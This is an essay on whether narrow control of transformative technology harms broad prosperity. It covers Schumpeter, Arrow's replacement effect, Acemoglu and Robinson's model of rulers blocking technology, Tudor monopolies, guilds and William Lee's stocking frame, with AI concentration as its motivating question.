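# Narrow control of transformative technology: the historical record and the concentration of AI

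## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Narrow control of a technology means that a small group can decide who may use, build or improve it. Craft guilds, monarchs, railway companies, telephone monopolies and governments with atomic secrets have all had such control, and economists and historians still disagree about how it affected everyone else. One common view is that a powerful new technology brings less prosperity to most people when a small group controls it and has reasons to block rivals.

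AI has revived the question because its development is so concentrated. In June 2025 the economist Simon Johnson said that, excluding China, whose spending is unknown, 95 percent of the money going into AI was in the United States (Edwards, 2025, *Tech's Winner-Take-All Trap*). In *Nobel Lecture*, Johnson's fellow Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu (2025) suggests that AI may be a "critical juncture", a period of disruption in which small differences between countries' institutions can grow into large differences in who gains.

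### Three links

The view is a chain of three claims, and it breaks if any one of them fails.

1. Control: a small group controls the technology.
2. Blocking: that group stops or delays rivals, or uses of the technology that threaten it.
3. Harm: most people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

The control link fails when outsiders can get in, for instance by inventing around a patent. The blocking link fails when those in control would rather sell to everyone, as the owner of a popular film usually would. The harm link is the hardest to judge, because it depends on whether people are worse off than they would otherwise have been, not on whether they are worse off than before. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent over twenty years under narrow control and would have risen by 30 percent under wide control. The harm link then holds even though most people are richer than they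 were. If wages would not have risen at all without the controlling firm's investment, the same 10 percent counts in the firm's favour.

### The basic terms

A printer manufacturer has narrow control over ink when its printers accept only its own cartridges, because it decides who may make ink for them. If another company sells cheaper cartridges that fit, and the manufacturer sends out a software update that makes its printers reject them, the manufacturer is blocking a rival. Blocking means action by those in control that stops or delays a technology or a rival who would use it. Failing to invent a better cartridge doesn't count as blocking. The two are easy to confuse because much of the economic theory is about firms that fail to invent.

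An incumbent is a firm or ruling group that already holds a market or political power. The taxi companies in a town are incumbents when a ride-hailing app arrives.

Broad prosperity means gains that reach most people, seen in wages, prices, access and health as well as in total output. A new vaccine that every clinic stocks at a low price adds to broad prosperity, but the same vaccine may earn its maker just as much revenue and add very little if only the rich can afford it.

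Extractive institutions are rules that let a few take income from the many, and inclusive institutions are rules that open markets and politics to most people. If only the mayor's relatives can get a licence for a stall in a market town, and everyone else has to rent from them, the licensing rule is extractive. It would be inclusive if any resident could have a stall for the same modest fee. Secure property for an elite is poor evidence that a society's institutions are inclusive, because extractive rules can look orderly to the people they favour. Acemoglu's example is colonial Barbados, where English planters held their land and their enslaved workers securely while most of the population had no right even to their own labour.

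### Market share, the power to exclude, and political power

People often use the word "monopoly" for all three of these, and a firm can have any one of them without the others.

Market share is a firm's portion of a market's sales. The power to exclude is the ability to keep competitors out, whether through a patent, a licence rule, ownership of something every competitor needs, or the cost advantage of a natural monopoly (a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more). A firm can have a large market share without this power. For example, a restaurant may serve most of the diners in a small town and still have no way to stop a second one from opening.

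In *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (1950; first published 1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter reserved the word monopolist for a single seller whose market is closed to newcomers. On that definition, a village grocer on the Ohio River may be a true monopolist for the hours or days of a flood. Schumpeter thought that such a monopoly hardly ever lasts long without the support of public authority. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow similarly classed a firm that is alone in its market for now, but cannot keep out newcomers who have their own inventions, as closer to competitive than to monopolistic. The two economists stand for opposite sides of the debate, but both treat closed entry as what matters.

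Market share is a particularly bad guide where technology changes fast. Shapiro (2012) points out in *Competition and Innovation* that a firm that wins a contest to innovate often ends up with most of the market, so a high share may result from fierce recent rivalry. Research is also a fixed cost that a large seller can spread over more units, which pushes these industries towards a few big firms even when no firm has shut out its rivals.

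Political power is the ability to shape the rules. Acemoglu distinguishes power that the formal rules confer, such as a king's right to grant charters, from power that comes from money, organisation or the threat of unrest. Economic power can become political power. In Venice in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, a few patrician families used their growing wealth to monopolise politics, and the city's inventiveness suffered. By 1900, Standard Oil and a few other giant companies had also gained political influence in the United States, but according to Acemoglu, the reforms of the following decades, including antitrust laws, stopped them from closing the economy to new firms.

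Italian data give some idea of how these kinds of power go together in ordinary business. *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) counts a firm as politically connected if it employed local politicians. Market leaders were much more likely than other firms to be connected and much less likely to innovate. Connected firms survived longer and grew faster in staff and revenue, but not in productivity. The paper concludes that, for the economy as a whole, the losses from slower growth and from resources staying in the wrong firms outweighed the gains from connections. The data cover only one country, and some other cause may explain both the firms' market lead and their lack of innovation. Still, one would expect this pattern if political ties protect incumbents from better rivals.

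### Schumpeter's case for large firms

Schumpeter saw capitalism as a process that keeps destroying its own structure and building a new one. He called this creative destruction, a term that now means growth in which new products and firms displace old ones. In his account, the competition that matters comes from new products and methods, which threaten a firm's existence and not just its profit margin. The threat of such competition disciplines even a firm with no visible rival.

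Schumpeter therefore argued that some restrictions help. Investing is risky when technology changes suddenly, and few people will do it without some protection, such as a patent, a trade secret or a long contract. He compared such restrictions to brakes, which let a car travel faster than it otherwise could. He even said that perfectly free entry into a new field may mean that nobody enters it.

Schumpeter's evidence was the standard of living. He argued that if one prices the goods in a worker's budget from 1899 on by the hours of labour needed to buy them, the improvement was at least as fast under big business as before it, and the goods that improved most came from large concerns. He also pointed to the American car industry, which many firms entered after 1916. Most were gone by 1925, and the three strongest came to hold over 80 percent of sales. He saw no obvious reason to think perfect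 competition would have given the public better or cheaper cars.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. Schumpeter himself wrote of the past in general that "We have a very imperfect idea of what might have happened" without restrictive agreements. The same warning applies to his own figures, which show that living standards rose alongside large firms but not how far they would have risen otherwise. He also conceded that many restrictions do harm and that a cartel system covering the whole economy might sabotage all progress. His position therefore allows that narrow control can hurt most people, though he rejected the idea that it generally does.

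### Arrow's replacement effect

Arrow asked how much an invention is worth to a firm that already has a monopoly, compared with an inventor who has nothing to lose. Take an invention that would bring its sole owner profits of 150 a year. A newcomer who earns nothing today gains the whole 150. A monopolist who already earns 100 a year from the old method gains only 50, because the new profits replace the old ones. If developing the invention costs the equivalent of 80 a year, the newcomer goes ahead and the monopolist does not. In general, with profits of P before the invention and P′ after it, the monopolist's incentive is P′ − P and the newcomer's is P′. The economist Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect. (Its political cousin, the political replacement effect, is the rise in a ruler's risk of losing power that comes from allowing a new technology.)

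The newcomer collects the full P′ only if the invention cuts costs so far that even a monopoly price for the new method is below the old cost of production. With a smaller improvement, the cost of the old method caps the price. Arrow showed that the monopolist still has less to gain than the newcomer. For example, if buyers take 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price, and each unit costs $60 to make, a monopolist charges $80, sells 20 units and earns $400. Under competition the price is $60 and buyers take 40 units. If an invention cuts the cost to $50, the monopolist lowers the price to $75, sells 25 units and earns $625, a gain of $225. In the competitive market, an outside inventor can charge producers a royalty of $10 on each of the 40 units and earn $400.

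The replacement effect matters less for larger inventions. Arrow found that the ratio between the two incentives shrinks as the cost saving grows. If the invention in the first example were worth 10,000 a year, the monopolist would gain 9,900 and would hardly hesitate. The effect is therefore a rather weak reason for a secure monopolist not to invent a technology that transforms an economy.

Existing profits may give an incumbent a much stronger reason to block newcomers. Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its market, so it had no one to keep out. If a newcomer could instead invent a product that wiped out the old one, the incumbent would stand to lose its 100 a year, and it would pay up to that much for a law or a lawsuit that kept the newcomer away. Or it could try to invent the product first. Since it would lose its old profits either way, the invention would be worth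 the full 150 to it, as much as to the newcomer. Theory alone does not settle which course an incumbent will take.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) tests part of this by modelling the choices of hard disk drive manufacturers between 1981 and 1998. Incumbents had strong reasons to move first and substantially lower costs than entrants, yet they adopted the new generation of drives later. In the model, the fear of undercutting sales of their existing products explains at least 51 percent of the delay. This finding concerns incumbents' own slowness to innovate, which is different from stopping others from innovating.

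Arrow's result has limits. He allowed that a monopolist may keep more of an invention's value because imitators cannot capture it, and that this advantage must be weighed against the replacement effect. He also found that even competition produces less invention than would be best for society. And his result covers only cheaper ways to make the same product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can reverse when a new product sells alongside the old one. In its model, a monopolist selling both products has more to gain than a newcomer competing with a seller of the old one, provided the new product is better.

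Shapiro argues that Arrow and Schumpeter are compatible, which seems mostly right. Schumpeter was largely concerned with what a firm can expect after it innovates, and Arrow with what it has beforehand. A firm tries hardest to innovate when it has few sales to protect now and can expect to keep many if it succeeds. Shapiro adds that some of the research behind the slogan "competition discourages innovation" measures competition by how easily others can copy an invention. Easy copying does weaken the incentive to invent, but that is little evidence of what happens when an incumbent shuts out a rival with a different idea.

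The disagreement has practical consequences. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission declined to challenge a merger between Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two firms working on enzyme replacement therapies for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The commission's chairman reasoned that no general link between competition and innovation had been established. Shapiro would have presumed the opposite and made the firms show that merging would help their research.

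### What evidence would test each link

Evidence of control has to be about exclusion. Sales figures are a start, but it is more useful to know whether people who tried to enter needed permission, who could refuse it, and whether anyone got in anyway.

Blocking requires an identifiable act and a technology or rival that would plausibly have succeeded without it. Schumpeter gave two innocent explanations for unused patents, which are often cited as evidence of blocking. The invention may not work well enough to sell, or the firm may sensibly be waiting because a better version is on its way and replacing its machinery at every step would be wasteful. There are still good general reasons to expect some blocking. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025), in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, warned that established companies and interest groups will block innovation unless societies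 manage the conflicts that creative destruction brings.

The strongest evidence on harm comes from comparing narrow control with wide control of the same technology, across countries or within one industry before and after a court or government forced it open. The outcomes to compare are wages, prices, access and health. Both comparisons can mislead, because countries with narrow control tend to differ in other ways that also affect prosperity, and a government may open an industry just when the technology is about to get cheaper anyway. Even if a monopoly was unattractive, the link between narrow control and harm fails in that case if most people did as well as in a fair comparison case.

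The most awkward case is a technology that might not have existed without the prospect of controlling it. Narrow control should then be compared with having no such technology, at least for a time, and it can be the better outcome. The length of that time depends on how close other inventors were. Shapiro notes that when others would have developed the same product independently, the first firm contributes only the value of having it sooner. If a rival was two years behind, the first firm gave the public two extra years' use of the invention, which does not by itself justify a twenty-year monopoly.

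## Why a ruling group might block technology: the theory, 1962–2025

Like the monopolist in Arrow's account, a king, a landed aristocracy or a ruling party has income to protect. It also has political power to protect, and can use laws, police and soldiers to do so. It is still puzzling that such a group would block a technology that makes its country richer, because a richer country can pay more tax. Economists have mostly argued either that powerful people would lose income from the change or that they would lose power, and which groups are likely to block technology depends on which explanation is right.

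### Interest groups and protected incomes

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) dealt with how latecomers that wanted industry could make up for the conditions they lacked. In lectures published in 1970, he recognised that some governments did not want industry, and wrote that Austria-Hungary's had come to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". If some states opposed industry, a theory of why countries stay poor has to explain what their rulers feared. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) took up that problem.

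By then other economists had spent decades on a different explanation, based on interest groups. Simon Kuznets raised it in 1968, and Mancur Olson developed it in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Olson started from the idea that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little at stake. If a new loom would put a thousand weavers out of work and save a million buyers a few pence a year, the weavers will protest without organised opposition from the buyers. Joel Mokyr's history of technology, *The Lever of Riches* (1990), describes many attempts by skilled artisans to keep out new machines. The most famous were those of the Luddites, English textile workers who fought mechanisation in the early nineteenth century.

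Krusell and Ríos-Rull (1996), in *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth*, turned the idea into a model with a long cycle. People who adopted the last technology have enough political influence to get the next one prohibited. Innovation resumes only as they leave the economy, and the people who then adopt the new technology have the same reason to prohibit its successor. An early version, *Choosing Not To Grow* (1992), assumes that voters cannot trade votes. Without that assumption, the winners from growth could pay the losers for their votes, and both might come out ahead.

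Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott made a similar argument in work published between 1997 and 2000, including the article *Monopoly Rights: A Barrier to Riches*. Their concern was with groups whose monopoly rights protect the rents they earn from current methods. (A rent, in this sense, is income above what it would take to keep someone in the business.)

This kind of blocking does not require riots or bans. The University of Exeter's *Resistance to Technology Adoption* lists lobbying against deregulation and free trade, and deliberate failure to protect property rights, which discourages investment in new methods. The last tactic is hard to prove because courts may be weak for many other reasons.

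### Why not tax the gains?

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the groups that block a new technology are "political losers", which have power and expect the technology to weaken that power. They consider the economic-losers hypothesis, that groups block a technology because it would lower their income, incomplete. They argue that economic losers without political power cannot stop the technology, and that those who have power and expect to keep it do better by letting the technology in and taxing the people who profit.

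Their model has a ruler who also owns the only firm in an industry. Suppose this ruler collects 50 a year in taxes from the public and earns 30 from the country's only ironworks. A rival with a much better furnace would put the ironworks out of business, but the ruler could tax the rival 45 a year. Keeping the rival out costs 5. A ruler who is certain to stay in power gets 50 + 30 − 5 = 75 by blocking the rival and 50 + 45 = 95 by allowing it, and so allows it, even though the ironworks closes. Now suppose the new industry would cut the ruler's chance of staying in power to 70 percent, and a ruler who loses power gets nothing. Allowing the rival is then worth 0.7 × 95 = 66.5, which is less than 75, so the ruler blocks it.

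The objection is a good one, but it doesn't hold in every case. If the rival's furnace were only slightly better, so that taxing it brought in 20, a perfectly secure ruler would get 70 from allowing it and 75 from blocking it. So even in the paper's own model, lost income can be reason enough to block a modest improvement. A state that is bad at collecting taxes may have the same reason to block a large one. Acemoglu and Robinson knew about this problem but doubted that it mattered much, since a group strong enough to block a technology should also be strong enough to lobby for a share of the proceeds.

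By 2025 Acemoglu gave economic losers a larger role in his theory. The Nobel lecture treats them as a separate cause of blocking wherever powerful people lack good ways to tax or transfer the gains. One of its examples is South Africa in the later nineteenth century, where many Black farmers had begun to prosper. British and Dutch colonists did not want the competition, and they wanted cheap labour for their own farms and mines, so they adopted a policy of taking land from the Black population. The example concerns markets and land more than technology, but the colonists were clearly using political power mainly to protect their incomes.

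The 2000 paper also observed that economic losers have rarely stopped a major economic change, and that even the Luddites failed. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Acemoglu and Robinson did not count cases, and a technology that a guild or company suppressed early would probably not appear on a list of major changes.

### The 2006 model

The 2006 paper makes the argument precise with a game between a ruler and the citizens. Each round goes as follows.

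1. Every citizen produces an amount A. A new technology would raise this to αA, where α is greater than 1, and would cost nothing to adopt.
2. The ruler allows the technology or blocks it.
3. The cost of replacing the ruler becomes known, as a share of output. It depends partly on luck, and it can be negative if the ruler is so incompetent that the country would gain from a change.
4. The citizens keep the ruler or install a new one.
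5. A new ruler decides whether to adopt the technology, and always does.
6. Whoever is in power collects taxes. A ruler who has lost power gets nothing from then on.

The citizens already have the technology's benefits if the ruler has allowed it, so they replace the ruler only when the cost of doing so is below zero. If the ruler has blocked it, a replacement would bring them extra output of α − 1, so they replace the ruler whenever the cost is below that amount. With α = 1.1, they would give up as much as 10 percent of output to replace a ruler who blocks the technology.

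Two parameters describe the ruler's position. The first, μ, is the average cost of replacing the ruler once the technology is in use, so it measures how secure the ruler is. The actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of this average. If the ruler blocks the technology, the average cost is γμ, where the second parameter, γ, is at least 1. With γ = 3, a ruler who blocks the technology is, on average, three times as costly to remove as one who allows it. A higher γ therefore means that innovation erodes more of the ruler's security.

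It follows that a ruler who allows the technology keeps power with probability ½ + μ, and a ruler who blocks it keeps power with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). The ruler allows the technology if

αP[½ + μ] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)],

where P stops a value from going below 0 or above 1, so that it remains a probability. The α on the left is there because a ruler who allows the technology and survives has more output to tax. With α = 1.1 and γ = 3, the results are:

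| Security (μ) | Chance of keeping power if the ruler allows | Chance if the ruler blocks | Left side of the condition | Right side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 55% | 0.605 | 0.55 | Allow |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1 | Block |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 0.88 | 1 | Block |
| 0.45 | 95% | 100% | 1.045 | 1 | Allow |

Rulers block when μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41. Below that range, the ruler has so little security that tripling it does not help much, and citizens readily throw out a ruler who withholds something they want. Above it, the ruler will almost certainly survive the change, and so allows it and collects the extra tax. Rulers within the range gain the most from blocking, because it turns a fairly safe position into a completely safe one. This result, the paper's most original, means that weakening a very secure ruler somewhat can make blocking more likely.

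Everything depends on γ being well above 1. If innovation did not erode the ruler's security at all, rulers would always allow it, since citizens prefer rulers who make them richer. At a μ of 0.2, the ruler in the example starts to block once γ passes 1.85. Acemoglu and Robinson give three reasons why innovation might make a ruler easier to remove:

- It may enrich a rival group, such as factory owners, who can then spend their money on contesting power.
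- It may change where trouble comes from. Suppose that a ruler has twelve provinces and twelve regiments, and knows that only three provinces are rebellious. Each of those gets four regiments. If factories and railways then change who is angry and where, the ruler no longer knows which provinces to watch and has to put one regiment in each.
- Rulers who have lasted are usually well suited to the conditions they rule under, and new conditions may not suit them.

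Rulers also have less reason to block larger improvements. In the basic model, a ruler with any security never blocks a technology that at least doubles output, whatever γ is, because doubled revenue makes up for even a 50 percent chance of losing power. Arrow's replacement effect likewise weakens as inventions get larger. Rulers could still have reason to block a transformative technology, because such technologies tend to arrive in small steps, and each factory or railway line may raise output only a little while adding to the ruler's worries.

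The model is less useful for judging whether blocking harms most people, because it assumes that the technology raises every citizen's output. Under that assumption, blocking always leaves citizens as a whole worse off than they could have been. The assumption does not fit cases such as handloom weaving, where new technology eliminated workers' trade.

### Land rents and foreign armies

Rulers often have income besides tax. Acemoglu and Robinson extend the model by adding a rent from holding power, such as income from land worked by serfs, that stays fixed when the new technology arrives. Larger rents make blocking more likely. The ruler at μ = 0.45 in the table accepts a 5 percent risk of losing everything in return for 10 percent more tax revenue. If most of that ruler's income comes from land, the extra tax adds little to total income, but all of that income is still at risk. A ruler who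 values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's then blocks once the rent exceeds about 2.2 times the tax revenue. With large enough rents, a ruler may block even a technology that doubles output.

Rents also change how long blocking lasts. In the basic model, a country whose rulers block technology will always have rulers who block it. With rents, blocking can end on its own. Rulers fall from time to time, and every new ruler adopts a better technology, so taxable output gradually grows relative to the fixed rent. Eventually even established rulers may prefer to let technology in, though this could take a very long time.

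A skilled workforce also helps, because it makes the new industries more productive and so more worth taxing. But educated people may find it easier to organise against a ruler. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the fear that leads rulers to block technology may also lead them to neglect schools.

Foreign threats make rulers less likely to block a technology, since a country that falls behind is easier to invade. Suppose a ruler who blocks has an 80 percent chance of escaping invasion, and one who allows the technology has an 88 percent chance because defence improves in line with output. In the earlier example, rulers would then block only between about 0.11 and 0.33, instead of between 0.08 and 0.41. Those near the edges of the original range would now allow the technology, while those at 0.2 and 0.3 would still block it. A stronger foreign power therefore does not guarantee reform,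 at least when the technology is only a modest improvement.

### The Nobel lecture's version

Acemoglu's lecture puts these ideas into a broader framework, the "utility-technology possibilities frontier". On a graph with the welfare of the rich on one axis and the welfare of the poor on the other, the frontier is a line through the best combinations a society can reach with its technology and institutions. Some choices move the society along the line. Stronger unions favour poorer workers, for example, while heavy investment in automation tends to favour the people who own the machines. Other choices move the line itself, as when monopolies make the whole economy less productive. An elite may prefer a lower line if it gets a larger share there.

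An elite can keep a country on a low line without blocking any technology. In the lecture's algebra, workers put in less effort as the elite takes more of their pay. With the values Acemoglu uses for the graphs, an elite that takes more than half ends up poorer. It may still take more than half if it cannot credibly promise restraint, because workers who expect to lose their earnings will already have cut back their effort.

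The lecture also contains a simpler comparison for the elite's decision about a new technology. Suppose the elite gets 10 a year now, and with the technology would get 12 a year while it held power and 6 a year if it lost power. Let p be the chance that it loses power just after the technology arrives. If it survives that moment, it stays in power for good. The elite again values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's. Blocking is then worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. Allowing the technology is worth 12 for the first year plus 0.9 × [(1 − p) × 120 + p × 60], where 120 and 60 are the values of getting 12 or 6 a year for ever. The elite blocks if p is above about 37 percent and allows the technology if p is below that. For example, allowing it is worth 93 if p is 50 percent and 114.6 if p is 10 percent.

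Patience makes blocking more likely here, although economists usually expect patient people to invest more. If p is 50 percent, an elite that valued next year's income at 60 percent of this year's would allow the technology, because the extra 2 comes immediately and the possible loss comes later. A dynasty that plans for its grandchildren may therefore be more likely to block the technology than a general who plans to retire soon.

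The elite may also be able to let the technology in but keep it in the hands of its allies. Acemoglu gives the example of Egypt, where generals have become business owners. Suppose this yields 11 a year instead of 12 but cuts the risk of losing power from 50 percent to 10 percent. It is then worth 105.5, which is more than either blocking the technology or letting everyone use it. The country gets some of the benefit, and control stays narrow. This option seems at least as important as outright blocking, and someone looking only for bans would miss it.

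In the lecture, Acemoglu also argues that top-down rule can hold back innovation even when rulers welcome technology, because it discourages people from trying many different approaches. This would explain a failure to innovate rather than a decision to block technology. He cites his own study with Yang and Zhou (2022) of Chinese universities, which found that researchers shifted their topics to please deans, department heads and party officials who could help their careers. He suggests that China's attempts to promote innovation may suffer for the same reason. The study is about academics, though, and a firm that has to sell its products may have better reasons to ignore an official's tastes.

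### Can history test the theory?

Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to the nineteenth century. In their reading, landowners in Britain, and in Germany after about 1850, were secure enough to accept industrialization, while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary were powerful but insecure, and resisted it. Acemoglu and Robinson call such interpretations "speculative" and ask for proper measures of political competition and of elites' attitudes to technology.

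μ is hard to measure because it describes the ruler's security after the technology has arrived. In a country that blocked the technology, historians can observe only how secure the ruler was without it, which in the model is γμ. Two rulers with a γμ of 0.6 look equally secure before the decision, but one with a μ of 0.2 and a γ of 3 blocks the technology, while one with a μ of 0.6 and a γ of 1 allows it.

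The parameters are therefore easy to pick once the outcome is known. A longer draft from 2002 discusses China and the Ottoman Empire, both of which the published paper leaves out. Their rulers seemed very secure but still resisted change. The draft suggests that γ was high in both places and that the rulers were less secure than they looked. Many Ottoman sultans were indeed deposed or beheaded. Selim III, who introduced military and economic reforms in the 1790s, lost the throne in 1807 to an alliance of groups that felt threatened by them. The draft's account is sensible, but if the Ottomans had industrialised early, one could have explained that just as easily by saying that the sultans were very secure. Selim's fall also fits poorly with a model in which one ruler makes the decision, because Selim wanted reform and other powerful groups stopped it.

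Russia's defeat in the Crimean War raises a similar problem. The 2006 paper treats the defeat as evidence of a foreign threat, which should encourage innovation, but also as a blow to the tsar's security at home. In the model, a fall in security can make a ruler either more or less willing to innovate, depending on how secure the ruler was before.

The authors reply that their main contribution is more modest. They aim to show direct historical evidence that the mechanism mattered, and they quote historians who describe officials worrying that industry would bring revolution. This is decent evidence about motives, but much weaker evidence that very insecure and very secure rulers both let technology in. Testing that would require rating rulers' security without knowing what they went on to do.

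Britain's landowners did not resist industry, but this does not show whether ruling groups block technology because they fear losing power or because they fear losing income. Britain should be the best case for separating the two, because its landowners kept their political power while industry threatened the value of their land. However, the 2000 paper itself notes that land rents and prices in Britain rose during the first half of the nineteenth century and that the sustained fall began only in the 1870s. The landowners were therefore not losing money for most of the relevant period, and either theory would predict their tolerance of industry.

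Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers may block a technology that would make their country richer, because nobody can credibly promise to compensate them after they lose power. By reasoning that economists associate with the Coase theorem, the winners should be able to pay the rulers to accept the change and leave everyone better off. But a factory owner who offers the king a generous pension in return for railways has no reason to keep paying once the king has lost power.

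That argument is convincing for cash, but less so for a guaranteed share of power. Britain's landowners had the House of Lords, which protected their interests into the twentieth century. Prussia's landed aristocrats, the Junkers, had an alliance with the rising industrialists and a constitution that let them obstruct national laws they disliked. Both groups could enforce the promise made to them. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that such coalitions partly explain these elites' security, and that their theory needs an account of how coalitions form. Without one, it cannot explain why the Junkers found partners and the Russian nobility did not. Such deals can also harm people outside them. From the 1870s, the Junkers used their continued power to win protection for their farm products, which presumably made food more expensive for workers in the new factories.

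## Guilds, royal monopolies and the printing press, 1450–1750

Deals like the Junkers', in which rulers protect a group's income in return for its support, were common in European towns for centuries. People in the same trade formed guilds, and rulers gave them legal privileges. Monarchs also granted monopolies to individuals. Guilds and monopolies are both clear examples of narrow control, because the law restricted who could practise a trade.

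### How guilds and monopolists kept others out

Guild members usually had the exclusive right to practise their trade in a town, and sometimes in the surrounding countryside. Someone who wanted to sell shoes had to become a master shoemaker, which normally meant serving an apprenticeship of several years, paying a fee and winning the approval of the existing masters. Many guilds shut out women, Jews and people born outside marriage, and made entry cheaper for masters' sons. Some also limited how many apprentices a master could take or how much a workshop could produce.

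Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, explains why rulers enforced guild privileges. The privileges let guild members earn more than they would have under competition, and members passed some of the extra income to political elites in return for enforcement. Suppose a hundred weavers each earn an extra £2 a year because outsiders cannot compete. They can pay the town council £50 a year to fine intruders and still keep £150, while cloth buyers pay the full £200 through higher prices.

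A monarch could create a monopoly simply by issuing letters patent, a type of open letter. In the fourteenth century, Edward III used such letters to bring in foreign craftsmen to teach English apprentices. In the sixteenth century the letters began to include a temporary monopoly. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *Why Nations Fail* (2017), foreigners received 19 of the 35 patents Elizabeth I issued between 1561 and 1580, but only 2 of the 20 issued between 1581 and 1603. Elizabeth instead used many of the later patents to reward courtiers, who sold them on. Rewarding courtiers this way cost the crown nothing and did not require Parliament to approve a tax.

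The philosopher David Hume described some of the effects in his history of England, published in the 1750s and 1760s. In some places the price of salt rose from 16 pence a bushel to 14 or 15 shillings, roughly ten times as much. The holders of the saltpetre monopoly could enter any house to search for it, and they took money from people who wanted to be left alone. Hume was writing about 150 years later, so the figures may be exaggerated. Salt was also not a new technology, and monopolies of this kind mostly put a private tax on things that people already bought.

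Members of Parliament protested in 1601, and the queen promised to cancel the worst of the patents. James I promised restraint too, but did not keep to it. Parliament then passed the Statute of Monopolies in 1624, which declared most crown monopolies void and put disputes about them under the ordinary courts. It kept several kinds of exclusive right:

- The crown could still grant up to 14 years' monopoly to the "true and first inventor" of a new manufacture. Later patent law grew out of this exception.
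- Privileges for printing, gunpowder, saltpetre and cannon continued, as the online archive Primary Sources on Copyright notes.
- Guilds and town corporations kept their privileges.

The exception for guilds and companies was a large loophole, which Charles I used in the 1630s to give a newly formed company a monopoly over soap. The exception for inventors is easier to defend. An English court had reasoned in 1615 that someone who brings in a new trade at great personal cost deserves some reward, and that the public loses nothing it already had. Schumpeter's case for temporary protection is similar.

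### William Lee's stocking frame

In 1589 William Lee finished the stocking frame, a machine for knitting stockings, and showed it to Elizabeth I. She refused him a patent because, she said, the machine would take away her poor subjects' work and make them beggars. Lee tried France without success, then returned to England, where James I gave him the same answer. Acemoglu and Robinson, who tell this story in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), conclude that both monarchs feared mechanised knitting would be politically destabilising. Brandt's profile of Acemoglu, *How Do Governments Shape the Course of Innovation*, adds that England did not widely adopt the frame until two centuries later.

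There is little evidence for the queen's reply. Conversable Economist's *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019) traces it to an 1831 history of framework knitters by the trade union leader Gravenor Henson. Henson relied on the recollections of old stocking makers who had started their apprenticeships in the early eighteenth century, more than a hundred years after the supposed meeting. The historian Joan Thirsk, whom Merchants and Mechanics quotes, found no document to support it. At least one other part of Henson's account seems to be wrong. He wrote that Lee died of a broken heart in Paris in 1610, but Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024) cites a French document of March 1615 that lists Lee among Englishmen knitting stockings.

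The surviving records show that Lee had business troubles, but none shows a ruler or a guild stopping him from using the frame. The earliest is a June 1600 agreement between Lee and a partner, George Brooke, whom the government executed in 1603 for his part in a plot against James I. In 1609 a London guild, the Weavers' Company, admitted Lee as a "foreign brother" and asked for £1 for every machine he set up. By 1612 he had a new partner in Rouen.

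Even if the queen did say what Henson reported, refusing the patent left Lee, and anyone else who could build the frame, free to use it. In Henson's full version, the queen refuses to create narrow control. She says she might have granted a monopoly over silk stockings, but that the sole right to make stockings for all her subjects was too important to give to one person. The refusal may still have made it harder for Lee to attract investors, which is the kind of drawback Schumpeter had in mind.

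The frame also spread much sooner than the profile suggests. Knitting Together's *The Foundation of the Knitting Industry* gives about 600 frames in Great Britain in 1664, 8,000 in 1727 and 14,000 in 1753. Price and quality explain the slow start. In the 1660s a frame could cost £20 to £30, more than a worker earned in a year. The earliest frames reportedly made only 8 stitches to the inch, while surviving hand-knitted stockings from the period have 15 to 25.

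Frame owners then sought narrow control for themselves. London's framework knitters obtained a charter from Oliver Cromwell in 1657, and in 1663 Charles II extended their company's authority to all of England and Wales. The company set up courts in Nottingham and Leicester but could not control the trade. Employers moved to the East Midlands, where wages, rents and food were cheaper and guild rules had less effect. The Midland counties had a quarter of the country's frames in 1664 and 71 percent in 1753.

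Thirsk, in *Popular Consumption and the Mass Market in the Sixteenth to Eighteenth Centuries*, finds that hand knitting and frame knitting existed side by side for a century and more. Hand knitters could follow fashion faster and make a stretchier fabric, and needed only a pair of needles. Frame owners concentrated on fine silk and worsted, so hand knitters kept much of the cheap market.

### Did guilds mostly protect incomes or pass on skills?

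The stocking frame is only one machine, and historians disagree about how guilds affected technology in general. Epstein (1998) argues in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* that guilds arose to solve a problem in training. Suppose a master loses £5 a year on an apprentice for three years, in food and spoiled material, then gains £5 a year for four years. If the apprentice stays all seven years, the master ends up £5 ahead. If the apprentice leaves after three and takes the skill to a competitor, the master is £15 down, and few masters would take that risk. A guild that admits only people who have finished their term makes leaving early much less attractive.

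Epstein argues that guilds also helped invention, because skilled workers carried techniques from town to town and inventors could earn temporary monopoly profits. The main rival system was rural putting-out, in which merchants supplied materials to people who worked at home. He thinks it adopted new techniques more than it created them. His evidence comes mainly from guild rules, apprenticeship practice and other historians' studies of particular crafts. He also points out that guilds prospered for more than five hundred years, but this is weak evidence that they served the public. Ogilvie's theory predicts their survival just as well, because the members and the rulers who shared the profits had reason to keep guilds going.

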